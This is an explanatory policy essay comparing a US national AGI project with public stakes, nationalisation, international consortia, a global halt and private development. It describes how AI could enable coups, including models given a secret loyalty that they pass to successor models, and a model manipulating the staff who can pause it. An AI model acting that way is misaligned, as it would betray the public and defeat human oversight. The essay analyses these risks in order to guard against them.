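A senior employee on rotating duty would carry out the request for a pause and have no other role in it. This person would not talk to the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever requested the pause would have to justify it to the audit and monitoring teams within about an hour, and a serious case would go to the board within several more hours. The time limit matters because a spy could also request a pause to sabotage the project.

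The technical teams would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. They would do this before training began, before it resumed after the text-prediction stage, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model received wider access to data or computers. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators expect reactor designs to keep major core meltdowns to less than one in 10,000 years.

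Supervision would become harder as AI took over more of the research. If AI made the work 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

She accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the project followed its own rules, it would probably have to stop at some point and wait for a scientific breakthrough. The measures would be most useful in a project whose leaders were willing to accept delays, and the leaders of a crash programme to get ahead of China are the least likely to accept them.

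These safeguards would also depend on the president. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board on bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and suggests that a special inspector general could carry out the audits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and that June he dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners. A law can make such officials harder to remove, but it would not protect the board if the president ignored it and the courts acted too slowly.

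Nearly all of these measures would also work at private companies, and some would work better there. For example, a company's outside auditor can publish a warning or go to a regulator, while an auditor inside a secret government project might be able to tell only people who answer to the same president.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government but gave up within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

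AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, police officers and civil servants would remove much of this protection. A leader would need only the obedience of the machines and of the few people who maintained them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
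- Someone involved in training gives a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve everyone but acts for that person when it matters. If the model helps to train its successors, it may pass the loyalty on.
- A small group keeps the best AI for itself and uses it to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

Forethought argues that a single project would make such a coup easier because no other American developer would have comparable systems to defend against it. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial need to sell its best models. Fewer independent experts could detect a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, partly because one president would have to deal with all of them.

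A single government project would remove the check that separate companies place on the government, though that check is unreliable. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and customers. But OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon, so competition also limited what the refusal achieved. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

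The danger exists under private ownership too. If one company pulled far ahead by automating its research, its chief executive might control the most powerful AI in the world. Anthropic recommends that AI companies restrict what insiders can do with such systems, "up to and including the company's CEO". If there were several companies, the state and the other developers would have some chance of stopping a chief executive who misused the AI, whereas in a national project the person misusing it might also command the police and the army.

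### Limiting the project's power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to search models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most advanced systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

A national project could have a narrow job. In one of Forethought's designs, it would only do the first stage of training and test models for safety. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying political influence through advertising, or investing in media companies.

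Similar rules could stop a private company from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggests making the leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power. If it grew ninefold a year, as in an example from Anthropic's policy, the rule would limit the lead to about a year of normal progress. But selling weights would put more copies at risk of theft, so every buyer would need equally good security.

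The project could break any of these rules. A government could stop sharing its models by changing a policy, without losing customers as a company would if it stopped selling good products. Forethought has not found a convincing way to stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

Forethought therefore concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. It expects that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models, which would cancel much of the benefit for safety and security. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely, and that only a single project could prevent it, could accept its account of the dangers of concentrated power and still prefer a merger.

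The conclusion could also change if the government could secure one project but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain the companies. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. An accountable project with limited powers could be safer than a group of reckless, unregulated companies.

### Who has the better claim to control AGI?

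The democratic argument for a national project is that a handful of unelected executives should not decide how to use AGI if it could transform the economy and the balance of military power. Shareholders and boards do not always control these executives. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days. By contrast, voters can remove a president, and courts can order officials to follow the law.

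This is a strong reason for governments to have authority over AGI, but they don't have to own it. Governments set safety rules for airlines and drug companies without running them, and the bills before Congress would give the US government similar powers over AI. Direct control would be more useful if the technology changed too quickly for regulators to understand it from outside.

Voters also can't hold a project accountable unless they know what it is doing. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, so voters had no say in whether to build the bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version would keep Congress informed, but legislators who learn secrets often cannot discuss them with the public. A single administration could also be in charge of the project at the decisive moment. In August 2026, a federal judge found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic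 for publicly criticising it, which is a reason to worry about how officials would treat critics if they controlled the only advanced AI.

AGI would affect people in other countries, but they cannot vote in American elections. They can now buy AI services from several American companies unless the US government blocks access, as it did in June 2026 when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. A national project could make that kind of exclusion permanent.

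Polls do not show that Americans trust the government more than the companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions were about different tasks, and neither was about whether the government should build AI itself, so the answers do not show what people would think of a national project.

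In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of respondents preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred that it develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is awkward for supporters of a crash programme, but the question did not mention China or AGI, and people might answer differently if they thought a rival was about to get ahead.

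The table compares a single national project with several companies that remain separate.

| Issue | Likely effect of a merger | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between American developers | Improves | How well regulation could restrain separate companies |
| Theft by criminals and weaker states | Probably improves | Whether the government would otherwise secure several companies |
| Theft by China | Uncertain | Whether better protection outweighs a stronger motive to attack |
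| Leaks of research methods | Uncertain | How widely researchers share them inside the project |
| Risk of losing control of AI | Uncertain | Whether leaders use the end of domestic competition to slow down |
| Outside scrutiny | Worsens | How much Congress, auditors and the public can see |
| Public access to advanced AI | Probably worsens | Whether private companies can sell the project's models |
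| Risk of a coup | Worsens | Whether the limits on the project survive once it is powerful |
| Democratic control | Uncertain | Whether elected officials other than the president can stop the project |

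## What alternatives to a US national project have been proposed?

The alternatives to a US national project range from giving the public shares in AI companies to banning anyone from building superintelligence. Only private development is in effect, and since June 2026 the federal government has had much more control over the release of American companies' best models. The proposals differ in who would own the technology, who could build it and how compliance would be checked.

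| Alternative | Owner | Who could build AGI | How compliance would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stakes (Bernie Sanders) | Investors and a federal fund, half each | The existing companies | Tax officials, the Federal Trade Commission and public directors on company boards |
| Nationalisation (Spencer Ackerman) | The public | The seized companies | The government would run the companies itself |
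| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member countries | Only the consortium | Members would enforce a ban on everyone else |
| "CERN for AI" | Member countries | The joint laboratory and anyone else | Usually no limits to check |
| A body modelled on Intelsat | Members, in proportion to what they invest | The joint body, perhaps with rivals | Votes and contracts among the members |
| International halt | Companies keep today's models | Nobody, until members lift the ban | Inspectors would track AI chips and their use |
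| Private development under light rules | Investors | Any company that can pay for it | Courts, general laws and voluntary tests |

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would make the public half-owner of the AI industry without telling companies what to build. The transfer would work like this:

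1. The law applies to a company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is about half of what GPT-4 took.
2. The company has 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else it does.
3. The AI business issues new shares to the Treasury until the government owns half of every class of share.
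4. Whenever the business later issues shares to investors or staff, it gives the government an equal number.

A company with 100 shares would thus have to create another 100 for the Treasury, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The government would pay nothing for them, and each existing share would represent half as large a stake in the company. Because the rule covers every class of share, the government would also get half the votes in Meta's AI business, where Mark Zuckerberg would otherwise keep his majority.

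A seven-member commission would cast those votes. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law protects nuclear regulators in the same words, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025. The commission would also appoint directors to each company's board to promote safety, workers' welfare, fair competition and the environment, even at shareholders' expense. With exactly half the shareholder votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

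In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% annual payout would come to more than $1,000 for each American:

5% × $7 trillion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020

But the fund would own shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not pay dividends. To hand out $350 billion a year, the fund would have to sell shares, which the bill does not require, or the companies would have to pay out money they now spend on data centres. Congress would also have to approve the payments.

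The rule about later share issues could slow the companies down more than the original transfer would. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion, already half owned by the public, sells investors $100 billion of new shares. It must then give the government another $100 billion of shares for nothing. The company is now worth $1,100 billion, but the new shares make up $200 billion of that, so the old ones have fallen in value to $900 billion. Their private owners lose $50 billion, half as much as the company raised. Frontier companies have paid for much of their compute by selling shares, so many of them would have to borrow more or build less. Sanders might not mind, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

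Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) doubts that the bill would get through Congress or the courts, and notes that it covers a huge number of companies. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, but a court might decide that it takes property, and the government would then have to pay the owners. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027.

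### Should the government own shares?

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) makes the broadest case against public ownership. Thierer sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work, because companies try different things and customers choose among them. If the government owned the companies, he argues, officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches to support. He opposes partial government stakes as well as full nationalisation, and would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

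The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, adds that a single owner with directors at every AI company could stop the companies from competing. For that reason, American law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two rivals. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the public directors have the same goals.

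For people worried about a race to AGI, the main benefit of public ownership might be that it could help rival companies coordinate. An owner of half of every company gains little when one overtakes another, and could ask all of them to slow down together. The bill seems to rule this out, because it forbids any use of votes that coordinates how companies compete. The commission could probably still vote for the same safety measure at each company, but a joint pause could be challenged in court.

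Sanders's office says AI companies would bear the losses if they failed. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that public ownership would expose taxpayers to losses too, and would give future administrations power over tools that people use to find information and express themselves. Sanders is right that the government could not lose money it never paid, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a company. But Congress could still rescue one with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if voters' yearly payments depended on AI share prices.

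*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) answers that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Those benefits are a reason to prefer shares to Thierer's taxes, which would raise money without giving the public a vote. However, a government that owns half of an industry also profits from its growth, and so has a reason to regulate it leniently. A tax on profits and a separate safety regulator would avoid most of that conflict of interest.

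Some socialists also oppose the plan. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond 50% and says that executives who predict mass unemployment have little basis for calling public ownership unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to cheapen labour, and that changing the owner would not change that.

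### Interest in stakes on the right

Trump liked the idea of public stakes in AI companies before Sanders had published his bill. Asked about it on June 5, 2026, he said it would make the public partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration had already taken shares in more than a dozen companies in other industries, by the American Action Forum's count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance instead of taxing and redistributing the profits later.

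According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children.

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a much smaller stake than Sanders did. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a plan for each leading company to give the government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or roughly $125 per American. If that stake paid out 5% a year, the annual payment would be about $6 per person. A 5% stake would also not give the government control, so its main effect might be political.

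Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) that the offer of a stake in OpenAI looks like a payment to stop Trump from attacking the company. Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, expects such deals to make companies spend more time pleasing officials than customers. Both criticisms apply to a stake of any size. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in October the AI wealth fund was still only an idea being discussed.

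### Taking the companies over

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take the AI companies away from their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on October 30, he argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a weapon of mass destruction. He points to an Anthropic researcher who kept working on AI despite putting the chance of it killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Many readers thought he was calling for a bailout, so three days later he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called the Defense Production Act the "lever of victory".

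But the act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Ackerman himself mentions that France paid large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for banning a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue. His worry about extinction is more serious. However, a public owner could also lose control of AI, so nationalisation would reduce that risk only if the new managers were more cautious than the old ones.

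The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors lose interest in them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profit. A failing company would probably cost the government much less to nationalise than a healthy one. In November, however, investors paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic's shares, so Anthropic, at least, is not close to meeting the condition.

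David Sacks made the opposite argument in November 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser. He ruled out a federal bailout because the country had at least five major frontier companies, and others would replace any that failed. His argument is good if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker if demand for AI collapses and several fail together.

### Building AGI jointly with other countries

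Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in October 2023. Its members would develop advanced AI in one laboratory under tight security, share the benefits, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else in the world. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. The consortium would end the race between countries as well as between companies.

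The ban would be hard to enforce because members would have to detect secret projects in every country, which is as hard as enforcing a complete halt. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left the enforcement rules and the politics to others. A single laboratory for the whole world would also concentrate power more than an American one would. Their proposal spreads control among the member states so that no one president could command the laboratory, but this works only if the largest members cannot take it over.

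Some proposals call for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory that twelve countries founded near Geneva in 1954. CERN's members share its cost, and it does no military work and publishes its results. Most of the AI proposals would give scientists a large shared computing centre without stopping anyone else from building AGI. Such a laboratory could make research on controlling AI available to everyone. But it would add another competitor if it trained frontier models, and it would help every developer catch up if it published its methods. Supporters can reply that it could publish safety research and keep dangerous methods secret, though that would make it less like CERN.

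Forethought suggested in 2025 that Intelsat was a better model than the Manhattan Project, because AGI would probably have more commercial uses than scientific or military ones. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested roughly in proportion to how much they expected to use the system, and their votes depended on their investment. The American member began with about 61% of the votes but needed support from other members for important decisions. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The United States had enough control to get the system built quickly, and its control declined as other countries invested more.

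An AGI project modelled on Intelsat would give allies a share of the profits and some say over the technology. Aschenbrenner also wanted allies to join, but under American leadership. The main objection is that the Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed out of Intelsat and started its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A rival satellite network did little harm, but a rival AGI project would keep the race going. Forethought claims only that the United States and its allies would do better together than the United States would alone, which could be true even if China stayed out.

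More members would also mean more people who could leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs of the British mission did at Los Alamos. But allies can contribute knowledge, as British scientists did in developing the bomb.

Governments have paid for shared research and computers, but no group of them has publicly funded a joint laboratory to build AGI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI". On Berg and Ho's assumptions, one such site could train a model of Grok 3's size in less than four months. But the fund is less than half of what Alphabet invested in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a network for using AI in science, with €107 million. The Genesis Mission's $1 billion partnership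 with Japan has a similar purpose.

### An international halt

The most detailed plan for stopping AGI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for specific jobs such as driving cars.

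The agreement would limit the size of training runs and let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The right-hand column shows how long 16 of these chips would take to reach each training limit, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| Total FLOP | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed | About 9 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | About 2.5 years |
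| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | No upper limit |

The ban would cover every leading model of recent years. GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computation as the agreement would allow, and GPT-6 Astra about 940 times as much. Someone with 16 chips could secretly exceed the lower limit within days, but would need years to reach the upper one. A cheater in a hurry would need many more chips, which are easier to find. Inspectors would look for them in four steps:

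1. Police and intelligence agencies find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections.
2. Owners move any group larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, into monitored facilities.
3. Inspectors with access to the chips check whether they are running an existing model or training a new one.
4. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory. Only a few companies can make them, so this is easier than finding the old ones.

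Limits on computation would not be enough by themselves, because better methods let developers do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After six years of that, a permitted run could achieve as much as this one would today:

10²⁴ × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about three quarters of what GPT-6 Astra took. The agreement would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Enforcing the research ban is more practical than it sounds, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

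If a country broke the agreement or refused to join, the others would first impose export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Such disruption would closely resemble MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, except that states would have agreed on what justified an attack.

Many people will object that tracking chips and policing research would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree that this is a danger but think superintelligence would be worse, because it might give one to ten people control over everyone else. They compare their measures to existing limits on nuclear research and suggest narrow powers, international oversight and openness as safeguards. Their reply is convincing only if superintelligence is both likely soon and likely to concentrate power. To someone who doubts either, the measures would mean decades of surveillance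 for little benefit.

Supporters of racing object that the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit this. They also reject a pause by the United States alone, which they estimate would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their proposal therefore depends on China's cooperation. The November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival, but it did not call for a halt.

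A halt has also become harder since Scher and colleagues proposed one. They wanted to act before anyone had trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because once such AI existed, the coalition would have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of that research at the leading companies. The coalition would also have many more chips to find, and investors stand to lose much more money.

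Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign. They suggest beginning with confidence-building and transparency, then adding restrictions as governments come to trust one another. They would end the halt once researchers had a multi-year record of success in making AI pursue the goals people intend. Another possible condition is a cautious, globally monitored development project, so something like MAGIC could follow the halt.

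### How the strategies compare

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, rate four strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) by how much risk each would bring. The risks include "bad lock-in", which means harmful values or a harmful regime becoming permanent.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
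| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development under light rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher call a US national project "unacceptably dangerous" and light regulation "extremely unsafe". Compared with light regulation, a national project carries less risk of misuse, because a government can keep models away from terrorists, but more risk of war and lock-in. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into lasting dominance, and prevent anyone inside the project from seizing power. Failing at any of these could be disastrous.

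The ratings are judgements, and MIRI's pessimism about controlling superintelligence explains much of the result. A reader who thinks control is fairly easy would lower the ratings in the first column for both the national project and private companies, and would care more about how a halt would delay medicines and economic growth. The ratings also apply only if governments manage to carry out each strategy. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of a halt as a drawback, but its low ratings do not reflect the chance that countries sign an agreement and then cheat.

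Their more modest recommendation is that governments build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let them stop AI development if they decided to. This is easier to accept because a government could want that option without favouring a halt now. Governments would still need to know where the chips are, so some of the objections about surveillance would remain.

### Leaving it to private companies

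Defenders of private development think the United States leads in AI because it has left companies free to compete. In testimony to Congress, Thierer blamed heavy regulation for the weakness of Europe's technology industry and warned that American states were about to repeat the mistake. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, credits free enterprise with building the internet industry and calls federal ownership stakes a "Trojan horse for partial nationalization". On this view, investors should own the technology, anyone who can raise the money should be able to build it, and the government should punish actual harm through laws that apply to every industry.

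The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that a government building its own AI would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with the richest companies in history, and might choose sites for its data centres for political reasons. Corporate spending of nearly $800 billion in 2026 supports this view. The argument applies mainly to a new state laboratory, and less to contracts with existing companies, which already have the staff and equipment.

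Sacks argued in August 2025 that competition also protected the public from concentrated power, because the leading models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another, so no company was getting far ahead. That was still broadly true in December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had strong models. This may change if one of them automates its research first.

Barnett and Scher have "not seen a credible story" for how light regulation could last. They expected governments to step in as AI became important to the economy and the armed forces, and the Trump administration did so within about a year. They also worry that companies will give away models that help people make biological weapons. Some defenders of private development answer that society should invest heavily in defences, such as vaccines and secure software, and use AI to speed up that work. Barnett and Scher doubt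 this would be enough, because an attacker needs only one method that works and may have it before the defence is ready.

The general laws Thierer favors can handle many ordinary harms, such as fraud or a faulty medical product, because victims can sue, which gives companies a reason to be careful. These laws work less well for the dangers that led people to propose a national project or a halt. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost the world far more.
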